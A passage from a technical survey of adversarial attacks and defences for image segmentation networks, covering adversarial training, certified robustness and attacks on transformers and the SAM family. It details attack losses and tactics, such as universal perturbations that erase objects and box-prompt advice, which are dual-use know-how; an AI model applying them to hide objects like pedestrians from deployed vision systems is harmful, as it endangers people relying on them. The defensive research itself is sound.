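Croce and colleagues initialize the backbone with weights from an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier instead of an ordinary one, and call the method PIR-AT (Pre-trained ImageNet Robust adversarial training). The rest of the network starts from random values. They then train with PGD on the ordinary cross-entropy, with a budget of 4/255. Training with their new attack losses brought no improvement.

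The table compares the two starting points for a UPerNet with a ConvNeXt backbone on VOC. The scores are pixel accuracy, with SEA as the attack. The cost column is epochs × (attack steps + 1), divided by 50 epochs of ordinary training.

| Starting classifier | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 3× | 93.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 3× | 92.9% | 86.7% | 50.2% |
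| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 18× | 93.1% | 86.5% | 44.1% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 6× | 91.9% | 86.7% | 65.3% |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 6× | 92.7% | 88.6% | 71.7% |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 36× | 92.8% | 88.6% | 71.5% |

With 5 attack steps, starting from a robust classifier gives almost the same accuracy after 50 epochs as the ordinary start gives after 300. The main benefit here is therefore speed, although the robust start also gave higher accuracy at 12/255 (28.1% against 23.7%). The sixfold reduction in epochs excludes the adversarial training on ImageNet, but robust classifiers are freely available, and one can be used to start many segmentation networks. A larger backbone improved accuracy only slightly more, to 71.0% at 8/255.

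Other tests of this design gave similar results. The ten attacks of Halmosi and colleagues left 71.84% of pixels correct at 8/255, with slightly different image processing, and the strongest single attack in the 2026 comparison left 72.8%. The agreement is reassuring, but the tests are not independent, because all three included the masked and Jensen-Shannon losses. Croce and colleagues also checked for hidden gradients by transferring perturbations to one of their ADE20K networks. At 8/255, the transferred perturbations left at least 63.1% of pixels correct, while SEA, which attacks the network directly, left 33.3%. Direct attacks normally do more damage than transferred ones, as they did here, but DDC-AT's 2-step results showed the reverse.

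The results are much weaker on ADE20K, which has 150 classes. The best-known version, a UPerNet with the same ConvNeXt backbone, has a clean mIoU of 31.7%, compared with 41.1% after ordinary training, whereas the loss of clean accuracy on VOC was small. SEA reduces the adversarially trained network's mIoU to 17.2% at 4/255 and 4.9% at 8/255. Croce and colleagues believe their ADE20K networks were the first robust ones for the dataset.

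### The loss of small objects

Even the VOC result is less reassuring for small objects, because an attack can erase one and barely lower pixel accuracy. Mean IoU over the whole dataset can also stay high. Suppose one image has a bird of 100,000 pixels and another has a bird of 1,000. The network correctly labels 90% of the large bird and none of the small one, and it labels no other pixels as bird. The pooled IoU for birds is 90,000/101,000, or 89%. Averaging the two images' separate IoUs gives 45%.

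Halmosi and colleagues computed both versions for the PIR-AT network on VOC. Under their combined attack at 8/255, the usual mIoU fell from 72.09% to 32.79%, while the average over images fell from 74.07% to 13.20%. They conclude that the network is robust on large objects at the expense of small ones. Their example images fit this conclusion, since the attacks remove small birds completely from the segmentation but leave a large bird mostly intact.

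Small objects probably do not account for the whole difference. The IoUs of all the classes in an image must add up to at least its pixel accuracy, because no class's union can be larger than the image. VOC images typically contain two or three classes, including the background, so with 71.84% of pixels correct, the average IoU should be at least 24%. A score of 13.20% is hard to explain unless the average also includes classes that the network wrongly predicted, each with an IoU of zero. If an image had two classes at 80%, a few stray pixels labelled as cat would lower its average to 53% but would hardly affect the usual mIoU. Measuring how many pixels remain correctly labelled in objects of different sizes would separate the effect of small objects from that of wrongly predicted classes.

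Halmosi and colleagues argue that even the best networks they tested are not significantly robust. This seems too strong for PIR-AT, which still classifies more than 70% of pixels correctly at twice the perturbation budget used in its training, where ordinary networks classify none correctly. On object pixels alone, its accuracy falls from 86.39% to 52.99%, so its remaining accuracy does not come only from the background. The objection holds when small objects matter as much as large ones, for example when a car must avoid a distant pedestrian.

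### EroSeg-AT

EroSeg, the training attack from *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (January 2026), includes a correctly labelled pixel in the loss only if the network's confidence in the label is below a threshold that rises with the step number $t$:

$$\tau_t = 1 - 0.2\, e^{-0.8t}$$

The threshold starts at 0.80 and rises to 0.91, 0.96 and 0.98 over the next three steps. Object pixels get a weight of 0.7 and background pixels 0.3, because attacks that concentrated on objects had done more damage in a preliminary test.

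EroSeg-AT is adversarial training with this attack. The paper tests the trained networks at a budget of 8/255 against 10-step and 20-step PGD and against CW, an attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner designed for classifiers. The table gives mIoU for DeepLabv3 on VOC after training with 7-step attacks. RP-PGD, from 2025, is a training attack that focuses on object regions and their boundaries.

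| Attack used in training | Clean | CW | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 65.84% | 52.63% | 38.01% | 25.13% |
| RP-PGD | 69.28% | 52.77% | 39.06% | 26.01% |
| EroSeg | 71.49% | 54.62% | 39.88% | 26.59% |

EroSeg-AT has the highest score in every column, but its advantage is clearest on clean images. It leads RP-PGD by only 0.58 points under 20 steps of PGD. Its lead over RP-PGD averages a little more than one point across both network designs, both datasets and all three attacks.

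These tests cannot show how robust the networks are. Doubling the number of PGD steps from 10 to 20 lowered the mIoU of the EroSeg-AT network by 13 points, so a longer attack would probably lower it further. The paper does not report results under SEA or ALMA prox. The training objective includes a loss on clean images, and every network trained on half-clean batches that Halmosi and colleagues tested collapsed. On VOC, the PSPNet version of EroSeg-AT kept an mIoU of 32.67% under 10 steps of PGD. DDC-AT had kept a similar 33.8% under 6 steps, but stronger tests reduced it to almost zero.

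## Certified robustness for every pixel

DDC-AT withstood weak attacks, but its accuracy collapsed under stronger ones. A robustness certificate rules this out by proving that no perturbation up to a given size changes a prediction. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on a network's worst-case accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is only an upper bound.

A certificate for a segmentation has to cover hundreds of thousands of labels at once, rather than the single label a classifier produces, and one unstable pixel can invalidate a guarantee for the whole map. Formal verification programs can trace a whole set of possible images through a network's layers, but only if the network is small. FCN-VGG16 has 134 million parameters, while *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports that even the leading verification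 competitions only include segmentation networks with fewer than a million.

The methods that do scale mostly limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}$, instead of the largest change to any colour value. With colour values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.17 could change one value by 43/255 or every value by far less than 1/255.

### Smoothing a single label

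Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed the standard form of randomised smoothing for image classifiers in 2019. It adds Gaussian noise $\eta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value, runs the network $f$ on many noisy copies of the image and takes the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big]$$

Suppose the network gives a share $p$ of the noisy copies the label "pedestrian". An attacker who adds $\delta$ to the image moves the centre of the noise, but if $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the noisy copies come from nearly the same distribution as before. In the worst case, the share falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The label keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which is true for every perturbation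 shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius $R$ is 0.17 for $p = 0.75$ and 0.41 for $p = 0.95$. More noise increases the radius for a given $p$, but it also makes the image harder to recognise, which tends to lower $p$.

The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network's prediction on a single image. It is also probabilistic, because $p$ has to be estimated from a limited number of noisy copies.

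### Half a million tests

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the method to segmentation. (Marc Fischer is not the Fischer who removed pedestrians from segmentations in 2017.) They first considered treating the whole map as one label, but then a change to any pixel changes the label. If each of 524,288 pixels independently kept its label in 99.999% of noisy copies, the whole map would stay the same in only about 0.5% of them. Certifying each pixel separately and taking the smallest radius also fails, because one unstable pixel prevents a certificate for the image.

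Their algorithm, SegCertify, instead abstains at unstable pixels. It uses a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.75, and works as follows:

1. Run the network on 10 noisy copies and record the most common label at each pixel.
2. Run it on 100 new copies and count how often each pixel gets that label.
3. Test whether the count is high enough to show that the label's true share is above $\tau$.
4. Keep the label if it passes the test, and abstain otherwise.

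Every label that passes has the same radius, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. Step 2 uses new copies because a label chosen for being common in one set of copies would look too stable if tested on that same set.

If each test had an error rate of 0.001, half a million tests could produce hundreds of false certificates. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 524,288 pixels, each test is allowed an error rate of $0.001/524{,}288$, or about 2 in a billion. This keeps the chance of one or more false certificates in the image to at most 0.001. With $\tau = 0.75$, a label needs 89 of 100 votes to pass a single test at 0.001, and 98 to pass the corrected test. The correction is valid even though neighbouring labels tend to change together.

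Fischer and colleagues mainly use the Holm correction, which is slightly less strict. It sorts the tests from strongest evidence to weakest and divides the error rate by the number of tests remaining. On Cityscapes, this raised accuracy by 1.25 points in one of their settings and by about 0.2 points or less in the others.

A higher threshold gives a larger radius but requires more copies. If a label's true share were 0.95, all 100 copies would agree on it 0.6% of the time, so even a unanimous vote could not prove a share above 0.95 with an error rate of 0.001. The experiments with a threshold of 0.95 used 500 copies.

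### Accuracy, abstention and running time

The next table gives results for HRNet, a convolutional segmentation network, on 100 Cityscapes images of 2048 × 1024 pixels. The smoothed versions use the network trained with noise of $\sigma = 0.25$. In the half-size versions, the network receives a shrunken copy of the noisy image, but the certificate still applies to the full-size image.

| Version | Noise σ | Certified radius | Accuracy | mIoU | Abstained | Seconds per image |
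|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no smoothing | – | – | 97% | 81% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Trained with noise, no smoothing | – | – | 91% | 57% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Smoothed, full size | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 59% | 11% | 93 |
| Smoothed, full size | 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 6% | 40% | 92 |
| Smoothed, half size | 0.50 | 0.34 | 86% | 54% | 10% | 76 |
| Smoothed, half size, 500 copies | 0.50 | 0.82 | 82% | 49% | 16% | 229 |

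At a radius of 0.17, most of the loss comes from training with noise, which lowers mIoU by 24 points before any smoothing. Shrinking the image helps greatly at the higher noise level because, as Fischer and colleagues explain, resizing removes some of the noise. If each new pixel is the average of four old ones, the noise falls from 0.50 to 0.25, the level at which the network was trained.

The results are weaker on Pascal Context, which has 59 object and background classes in this test. At a radius of 0.17, the full-size version labels 55% of pixels correctly and abstains on 22%, with an mIoU of 22%. The ordinary network has an accuracy of 77% and an mIoU of 42%.

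### Denoisers and coarser labels

Removing the noise before segmentation can reduce the harm it does. In *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images, and then through a segmentation network. Neither network needs special training. The smoothing guarantee still holds because it applies to the denoiser and the segmentation network together as one function.

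A single denoising step worked better than many. At $\sigma = 1$, certified accuracy on Cityscapes was 47% with one step and 29% with repeated steps. In one example, repeated denoising removed a flower pot and a person reading. Denoising also increased the running time for a full-size Cityscapes image with HRNet from 93 to 131 seconds.

Laousy and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 21 points over earlier methods, but this depends on a weak baseline. On full-size Cityscapes images at a radius of 0.34, their best system reached 65%, compared with 34% for SegCertify. SegCertify had already reached 86% on half-size images. Laousy and colleagues tested SegCertify on smaller images, but only with a network that had not been trained with noise.

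On Pascal Context, accuracy at a radius of 0.17 rose from 55% to 67%, although part of the gain comes from a stronger segmentation network. At a radius of 0.34, accuracy was 54%, only slightly above the 51% that SegCertify had reached at the larger radius of 0.42, using 300 copies and images at three-quarter size.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, reduce abstention by allowing less specific labels. Suppose 60 of 100 noisy copies label a pixel as car, 39 as truck and one as road. SegCertify would abstain, but the label "vehicle" has 99 votes and passes. The method uses a separate set of noisy copies to choose how coarse each pixel's label should be, so this choice does not bias the test.

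Coarser labels are also less informative, so Anani and colleagues give them less credit. With $K$ classes, a correct label that covers $G$ of them scores $1 - \log G/\log K$. A correct label that covers 4 of the 19 Cityscapes classes scores 0.53, and one that covers a single class scores 1.

On Cityscapes at a radius of 0.17, the method lowered abstention from 7.3% to 5.2% of pixels, and from 19.3% to 13.7% at class boundaries. The average score rose from 0.89 to 0.90. On COCO-Stuff, which has 171 classes, abstention fell from 21.7% to 14.2% and the score rose from 0.52 to 0.54. The gains in score are modest, but knowing that something is a vehicle may matter more for driving than knowing which kind it is.

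*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) replaces smoothing with conformal inference, which uses sampled outputs to estimate a region that will contain new outputs with a stated probability. Conformal guarantees generally apply to new examples drawn the same way as the samples. An attacker can search for rare exceptions, so these guarantees are weaker than ones that cover every perturbation of a given size.

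### Hiding every possible patch

An adversarial patch can change the colours inside it by any amount, so limiting the perturbation's norm is of little use. Demasked smoothing, from *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, instead assumes a single patch of a known maximum size. It hides different parts of the image, fills them in with an inpainting network and segments each reconstructed version. The method has two modes, recovery and detection.

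Recovery aims to keep the correct label despite the patch. The defender divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and makes, for example, five versions, each showing only every fifth column. A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, so it can affect at most two versions. If all five versions give a pixel the same label on the clean image, at least three will still give that label after any permitted patch attack, so the majority label cannot change. This guarantee holds with certainty and has no sampling error.

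Detection allows the patch to change a label but guarantees an alert when it does. Each version of the image hides one vertical strip, and the strips overlap enough that at least one hides the patch completely. That version is the same with or without the patch, so the network gives it the same label as before the attack. A pixel passes only if its label in every version matches the network's ordinary prediction. If the patch has changed that prediction, the label from the version that hides the patch will differ and trigger an alert.

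The table shows results for BEiT-B, a transformer, on ADE20K. The last two columns give the share of each class's pixels that are both correct and certified, averaged over classes. A class is large if it covers, on average, more than 20% of the area of the images in which it appears.

| Mode | Patch size | mIoU on clean images | Pixels correct and certified | All classes | Large classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
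| Recovery | 0.5% of image | 24.9% | 46.2% | 13.0% | 41.3% |
| Detection | 1% of image | 53.1% | 63.6% | 32.6% | 57.3% |

Recovery reduces the network's clean mIoU by more than half because each version shows only a small part of the real image. Detection leaves the segmentation unchanged but gives false alerts on 20% of correctly labelled pixels. The guarantee also does not prevent an attacker from using a patch to trigger alerts.

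Neither recovery nor detection can protect an object that the patch covers completely. The method is faster than SegCertify. Certifying all 2,000 ADE20K validation images on five GPUs took about 1.2 hours for recovery and 2 hours for detection, or roughly 2 to 4 seconds per image.

### Bounding the change in the output

Massena and colleagues avoid sampling by building a network whose output cannot change much faster than its input. A network is $L$-Lipschitz if, for any perturbation,

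$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

where $f(x)$ contains the logits of all pixels. The constants of successive layers multiply, so they constrain every layer to keep the product small. Their network is a version of DeepLabV3.

Let $m_i$ be the gap between the highest and second-highest logits at pixel $i$. The smallest change that closes the gap lowers the first logit by $m_i/2$ and raises the second by $m_i/2$, which has a length of $m_i/\sqrt{2}$. A perturbation therefore needs a length of at least

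$$r_i = \frac{m_i}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

to change that pixel's label. To change a set $A$ of labels, it needs enough length for all of them together:

$$\sum_{i \in A} r_i^2 \le \|\delta\|_2^2$$

If every pixel has $r_i = 0.001$, a perturbation of length 0.1 can change at most $0.1^2/0.001^2 = 10{,}000$ labels, or about 1% of a 1024 × 1024 image. When the values of $r_i$ differ, we find the worst case by sorting the pixels by $r_i$ and adding up $r_i^2$, smallest first, until the sum reaches the squared length of the perturbation. Pixels that are already wrong add nothing to this sum.

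The same calculation gives a guaranteed minimum for pixel accuracy, or a maximum for the share of an object's pixels that an attack could make the network miss. It can also bound how many labels differ from the network's clean prediction, which requires no human labels. For the IoU of a class, the calculation covers every way to divide the budget between removing correct pixels and adding false ones. Run in reverse, it finds a perturbation length below which no attack can cause a chosen amount of damage. ALMA prox bounds this length from above by searching for the smallest perturbation that succeeds.

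The table compares the Lipschitz network with SegCertify on Cityscapes images of 1024 × 1024 pixels. The SegCertify results come from an unconstrained network, and abstentions count as errors.

| Certified length | Method | Network runs per image | Certified accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lipschitz | 1 | 81.8% | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | SegCertify | 80 | 83.1% | 62 |
| 0.17 | Lipschitz | 1 | 77.3% | 0.1 |
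| 0.17 | SegCertify | 60 | 38.9% | 60 |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 120 | 84.8% | 63 |

The Lipschitz network is about 600 times faster than SegCertify, and its guarantee does not depend on chance. But SegCertify's time hardly changes when the number of network runs doubles, so most of that time probably goes into the statistical tests. With 120 copies there are only 121 possible vote counts, so a program could calculate the test result for each count once and look it up for every pixel. That would make SegCertify much faster, although it would still need many runs of the network.

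The guarantees are much weaker for small objects. For the class "person" on Cityscapes, the IoU is 47.4% on clean images, but the guaranteed minimum is 31.8% at a length of 0.01, 11.4% at 0.05 and 3.8% at 0.10. The guaranteed pixel accuracy at 0.10 is still 81.8%. On images from colon examinations, the certificate at the same length guarantees only that an attack can't make the network miss more than 61% of polyp pixels. A real attack might do less damage, because the calculation includes changes to the logits that no change to the image can produce.

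### Certified lengths and attack budgets

The certified radii are much smaller than the perturbations that the usual attack budgets allow. Changing every colour value of a 2048 × 1024 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation of length 79. If the attacker may change every value, a radius of 0.17 guarantees protection only up to a budget of 0.017/255 per value, and SegCertify's radius of 0.82 only up to 0.083/255. The certificates do cover some perturbations that exceed a budget of 8/255, such as a change of 43/255 to a single colour value.

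Attacks measured by Euclidean length give a fairer comparison. Fischer and colleagues attacked an ordinary HRNet with perturbations of length 0.16, just below the certified radius of 0.17, and badly damaged its segmentations. They show examples, some chosen at random, but give no scores. A certificate at this radius therefore protects against attacks that can succeed on an unprotected network.

Other successful attacks lie outside the certified range. The average Dense Adversary Generation perturbation against the VGG-16 FCN would have a length of about 1.3 on a 500 × 375 image, more than seven times the radius of 0.17. That attack did not minimize the perturbation's length, so a shorter one might have worked.

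Massena and colleagues also attacked their own kind of network on 500 photographs of pets, using the most damaging of three attacks on each image. Accuracy under attack stayed above the certified minimum, and the gap widened as the perturbations grew. The certificates may be too pessimistic at larger sizes, or the attacks may have missed the worst perturbations. None of these certificates applies at the usual budget of 8/255, so the evidence that adversarially trained networks are robust there still comes entirely from attacks.

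## Attacks on transformers and promptable segmentation models

Most of the networks discussed so far are convolutional and give every pixel a class label. Since 2021, many segmentation networks have used transformers instead. Some newer networks also output masks instead of per-pixel labels. MaskFormer predicts a set of masks and a class for each, and the Segment Anything Model (SAM) returns a mask of the object the user points to.

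### Labels, classified masks and prompts

Segmenter, which Robin Strudel and colleagues introduced in 2021, cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 × 16 pixels. It passes the features of all patches through attention layers, computes class scores for each patch and interpolates between these scores. SegFormer, from the same year, combines features at several resolutions, and its scores are only 4 pixels apart. Both networks output logits for every class at every pixel, so an attacker can use the same losses as for a convolutional network. Segmenter's coarse scores limit how detailed a false segmentation can be, as interpolation does in an FCN.

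MaskFormer (2021) and its successor Mask2Former separate the shape of a region from its class. The network typically makes 100 predictions, called queries. Query $q$ has a mask value $m_{q,i}$ between 0 and 1 at each pixel $i$, and a probability $c_{k,q}$ for each class $k$, with "no object" as an additional option. The score of class $k$ at pixel $i$ is

$$s_{k,i} = \sum_q c_{k,q}\, m_{q,i},$$

and the pixel's label is the class with the highest score.

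An attacker can therefore relabel a whole object by changing the class of one mask. Suppose one query gives "car" a probability of 0.9 and has a mask value of 0.95 at some pixel, so the car's score there is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. The road query has a class probability of 0.98 but a mask value of only 0.05 there, so its score is 0.049. If the attacker shifts the first query from "car" to "no object" until the probability of "car" falls below about 0.052, the pixel becomes road, as do the car's other pixels with similar values. The mask's outline need not change. But another query might then detect the car, much as Faster R-CNN proposed new regions when Xie and colleagues attacked the original ones.

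These scores can cause problems in an attack written for logits because they usually lie between 0 and 1, and the softmax of such numbers is nearly flat. With 19 classes, a pixel whose correct class scores 1 and whose other classes score 0 would get a probability of only 0.13 for the correct class. If a wrong class scored 1 instead, the correct class would get 0.05. The cross-entropy gradients with respect to the correct class's score would be 0.87 and 0.95 in magnitude, so a confident correct pixel and a confident wrong one would count almost equally. Dividing each pixel's scores by their sum gives more useful probabilities.

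SAM, which Meta released in 2023, outputs masks without class labels. A transformer encoder computes features of the image, and a prompt encoder does the same for the user's points or boxes. A small decoder combines the two sets of features and computes one value per pixel, and the pixels with positive values form the mask. To remove an object from the mask, an attacker has to make the values of its pixels negative, but may have to alter the image before knowing which prompt the user will choose.

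### Transformers under weak and strong attacks

In *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues (2025) compared SegFormer with DeepLabV3+, a convolutional network with a ResNet-50 backbone. They trained both from scratch on Cityscapes, which rules out differences in pretraining. Under untargeted FGSM at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, DeepLabV3+ lost accuracy faster than SegFormer, relative to each network's accuracy on clean images. On clean images, DeepLabV3+ had an mIoU of 74.4% and SegFormer 67.8%. They trained DeepLabV3+ on images of 512 × 1024 pixels and SegFormer on images of 1024 × 1024, so architecture was not the only difference between the networks.

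The study was mainly about a training method that repaints parts of each image in the style of random paintings, so that the network relies less on texture. SegFormer networks trained this way kept about 80% of their accuracy on clean images under untargeted FGSM, almost regardless of the maximum perturbation size. In some targeted attacks, accuracy rose as that maximum increased.

A flat or rising accuracy curve is a sign that the attack is failing. An attacker who may change each value by up to 32/255 could still use a perturbation of 2/255, so worst-case accuracy can never rise with the budget. FGSM always uses the full budget, and Hamscher and colleagues suggest that its larger steps may have overshot. SegFormer was also much more robust than DeepLabV3+ to random noise, and an overshot FGSM step may act partly like noise.

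Croce and colleagues tested a transformer, Segmenter, much more thoroughly. They adversarially trained it and a UPerNet with a convolutional ConvNeXt backbone on ADE20K, using 5-step PGD at 4/255, then attacked both with SEA, their combined attack. The table gives pixel accuracy, and the models that started from a robust classifier were trained with PIR-AT.

| Network | Starting classifier | Epochs | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
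|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet | Ordinary | 128 | 68.0% | 52.2% | 24.6% | 2.5% |
| Segmenter | Ordinary | 128 | 67.7% | 49.0% | 25.1% | 4.8% |
| UPerNet | Robust | 32 | 68.8% | 56.2% | 30.6% | 4.5% |
| Segmenter | Robust | 32 | 68.1% | 55.5% | 34.2% | 8.7% |
| UPerNet | Robust | 128 | 70.5% | 55.5% | 26.4% | 3.1% |
| Segmenter | Robust | 128 | 69.1% | 55.3% | 33.3% | 8.9% |

At 4/255, the budget used in training, the transformer has no advantage. At 8/255, its lead depends on how the networks were trained. Segmenter is ahead by 0.5 points with ordinary initialization, by 3.6 points after 32 epochs with robust initialization, and by 6.9 points after 128. The last increase comes mostly from UPerNet losing 4.2 points with the longer training. The robust initialization also uses a different classifier for each backbone, and one may be better than the other.

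Segmenter's lead almost disappears in mIoU, where the two networks are never more than 0.4 points apart at 8/255. At 4/255, after 128 epochs of training from a robust initialization, UPerNet has the higher mIoU, 17.2% against 14.9%. Segmenter's extra correct pixels must therefore belong mainly to common classes.

As on Pascal VOC, the training procedure matters far more than the choice between these two designs. UPerNet trained from an ordinary initialization with 2-step attacks kept only 0.4% accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255.

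Later attacks on the robust-start networks gave similar results. At 8/255, Matyasko and colleagues reduced UPerNet to 27.5% and Segmenter to 34.0% with TsallisPGD. When they combined Tsallis attacks with different fixed values of $q$, Segmenter fell to 32.9%, close to its 33.3% under SEA. Segmenter's advantage at this budget is therefore unlikely to come from one poorly chosen loss. However, the comparison covers only one adversarially trained transformer and one convolutional network, and their decoders differ.

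Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues found that the order can reverse under local attacks. Perturbations transfer poorly from convolutional networks to transformers, but this protects a transformer only from attackers who lack a similar surrogate model.

### Removing a mask from SAM

Results on SAM show that a single-step attack can make a transformer look more robust than it is. In *Attack-SAM*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prompted SAM with random points and tried to remove the resulting masks, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They measured the IoU between the masks before and after the attack and averaged it over image-prompt pairs, since SAM has no classes to average over. The mIoU was 48.1% after FGSM and 4.9% after 10 steps of PGD. Neither SAM nor the SegFormer in the FGSM comparison was adversarially trained, so SegFormer's apparent resistance might also disappear within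 a few more steps.

If $v_i$ is the mask value at pixel $i$, their attack reduces the loss

$$\sum_i \big(\max(v_i, -10) + 10\big)^2.$$

They chose −10 because SAM's background values are often around that level. The gradient is 30 at a pixel with a value of 5 and 16 at a pixel with a value of −2. The attack therefore concentrates on pixels that are still firmly in the mask, while giving the removed ones a safety margin. Once a value falls below −10, its gradient is zero.

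Without the maximum in the formula, a pixel at −15 would have a gradient of −10, and part of the attack would go into raising its value back towards −10. With this version, the mIoU was 16.4% after 10 steps of PGD. The two versions performed almost equally under FGSM, probably because a single step rarely pushes values that low.

With other targets, Zhang and colleagues also enlarged a mask until it covered the whole image, moved it, flipped it or replaced it with a circle or square. In one example, a prompt on a dog produced a mask in the shape of a cow from another photograph. They report no success rates for these demonstrations, and some of the forged masks contain stray patches or remnants of the original object.

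### When the attacker does not know the prompt

A perturbation made for one prompt is much less effective with another. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the mask for one point and then prompted SAM with a different point, the mIoU was still 42.3%. They suspected that the perturbation had damaged only the area around the first point, so they computed new perturbations on many points at once. The mIoU fell to 12.5% with 100 points and 9.7% with 400. The extra prompts add relatively little computation, because each step runs the large image encoder only once and repeats only the small decoder.

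*Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) describes an attack that hides an object from any click within a chosen region. In one example, SAM cannot identify a corgi wherever the user clicks inside a box around it, but the rest of the image is unaffected. This is more like hiding a pedestrian in a street scene than ruining the whole segmentation. The attack also alters the image's frequency spectrum during optimisation to improve transfer to other models, and the paper reports success against real online services that use SAM.

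Another approach does not use prompts. SAM's image encoder produces the same features for an image whatever the prompt, so an attacker can distort them without running the decoder. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein proposed such an attack in 2023. However, it does not directly measure the effect on the masks, and a large change in the features may not produce an equally large change in every mask.

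### DarkSAM

In *DarkSAM*, Ziqi Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024) looked for one perturbation that would work on many images and prompts. Metzen and colleagues had computed universal perturbations in 2017, but their loss needed per-pixel class labels, which SAM does not provide.

For each training image, the DarkSAM attack places 10 random prompts and merges the resulting masks into a map of the image's main objects. One part of its loss pushes mask values towards −1 in the foreground and +1 in the background. A second part uses a wavelet transform to separate fine texture from overall structure. It rewards changes to the texture and penalises changes to the structure, because earlier work found that SAM relies more on texture than shape.

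Zhou and colleagues computed each perturbation on 100 images with a budget of 10/255 and tested it on 2,000 others. With point prompts, a perturbation computed on images from SA-1B, SAM's training set, reduced mIoU on ADE20K from 65.39% to 0.24%. One computed on Cityscapes reduced it only to 10.54%, perhaps because street scenes are less varied.

They call the attack "prompt-free" because the attacker does not need to know the user's prompt, but the kind of prompt used to compute the perturbation makes a large difference. The next table gives SAM's mIoU, calculated from their results as an average over four sources of training images and four test datasets.

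| Perturbation | Tested with points | Tested with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.0% | 76.9% |
| Computed with points | 4.4% | 39.7% |
| Computed with boxes | 9.4% | 10.4% |

Perturbations computed with point prompts leave SAM with about half of its mIoU when the user draws a box. Perturbations computed with box prompts work well whether the user gives points or a box. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a box gives more complete information about the object. A box also marks roughly where the object ends, which may make SAM's mask harder to remove. An attacker who does not know what kind of prompt to expect should therefore compute the perturbation with boxes.

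Perturbations made from SA-1B images gave the lowest mIoU in most tests with point prompts. With box prompts, perturbations made from MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, worked better on three of the four test datasets. On MS-COCO itself, SAM's mIoU was 27.38% with a perturbation from SA-1B and 2.97% with one from MS-COCO.

Zhou and colleagues also turned Attack-SAM and SegPGD into universal attacks. With point prompts, the universal version of Attack-SAM lowered mIoU by 1.4 to 13.2 points, compared with 50.6 to 77.1 for DarkSAM. Simply sharing a perturbation between images is therefore not enough to make a strong universal attack, though Attack-SAM may still be strong in its original form, which gives each image its own perturbation.

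SAM can have a low mIoU while returning very different masks. An empty mask and a mask that covers everything except the object both have an IoU of zero with the object. The loss would produce the second kind if it succeeded completely, but the masks in the published examples are mostly empty. An empty mask is obviously a failure, while a user could fail to notice that a well-formed mask is wrong.

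DarkSAM also worked against HQ-SAM and PerSAM, including with perturbations computed on the original SAM. Both variants reuse SAM's trained weights, so this transfer is weak evidence that the perturbations would work against an independently trained model.

### Video memory in SAM 2

SAM 2 (2024) extends SAM to video. It stores features of recent frames in a memory bank and combines them with those of the current frame, so the user can mark an object once and the model will track it. The memory can protect the model if an attack succeeds in only some frames, because the features stored from other frames still describe the object. A perturbation in every frame can also corrupt the memory.

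*Vanish into Thin Air* (2025) introduces UAP-SAM2, an attack that computes universal perturbations for use across video frames and prompts. The attacker has the public SAM 2 model and some public images or videos, but not the user's prompts. According to *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the work on UAP-SAM2 showed that attacks designed for SAM fail on SAM 2 because consecutive frames stay semantically consistent. UAP-SAM2 therefore increases the difference between the features of neighbouring perturbed frames, so that the model's memory of earlier frames no longer matches the frames that follow.

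### Concepts and text prompts in SAM 3

SAM 3 also accepts a short noun phrase, such as "yellow bus", and returns a mask for every matching object. A detector first estimates whether the concept is present in the frame and where, and a tracker with a memory like SAM 2's follows the objects through the video. This gives the attacker a new target, because if the detector finds no bus, SAM 3 outlines nothing, however clear the bus's edges are. Zhou and colleagues tried three older attacks on SAM 3 and found that segmentation got worse as the detector's confidence fell.

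Their own attack, AdvPCS, lowers that confidence directly. For text, point and box prompts, let $r_j$ be the detector's overall score for the object's presence with prompt type $j$, and $z_j$ its scores for individual candidates. For each frame, the main part of the loss is

$$\sum_{j} \Big( (r_j - \tau)^2 + w_j\, \|z_j - \tau\|_2^2 \Big),$$

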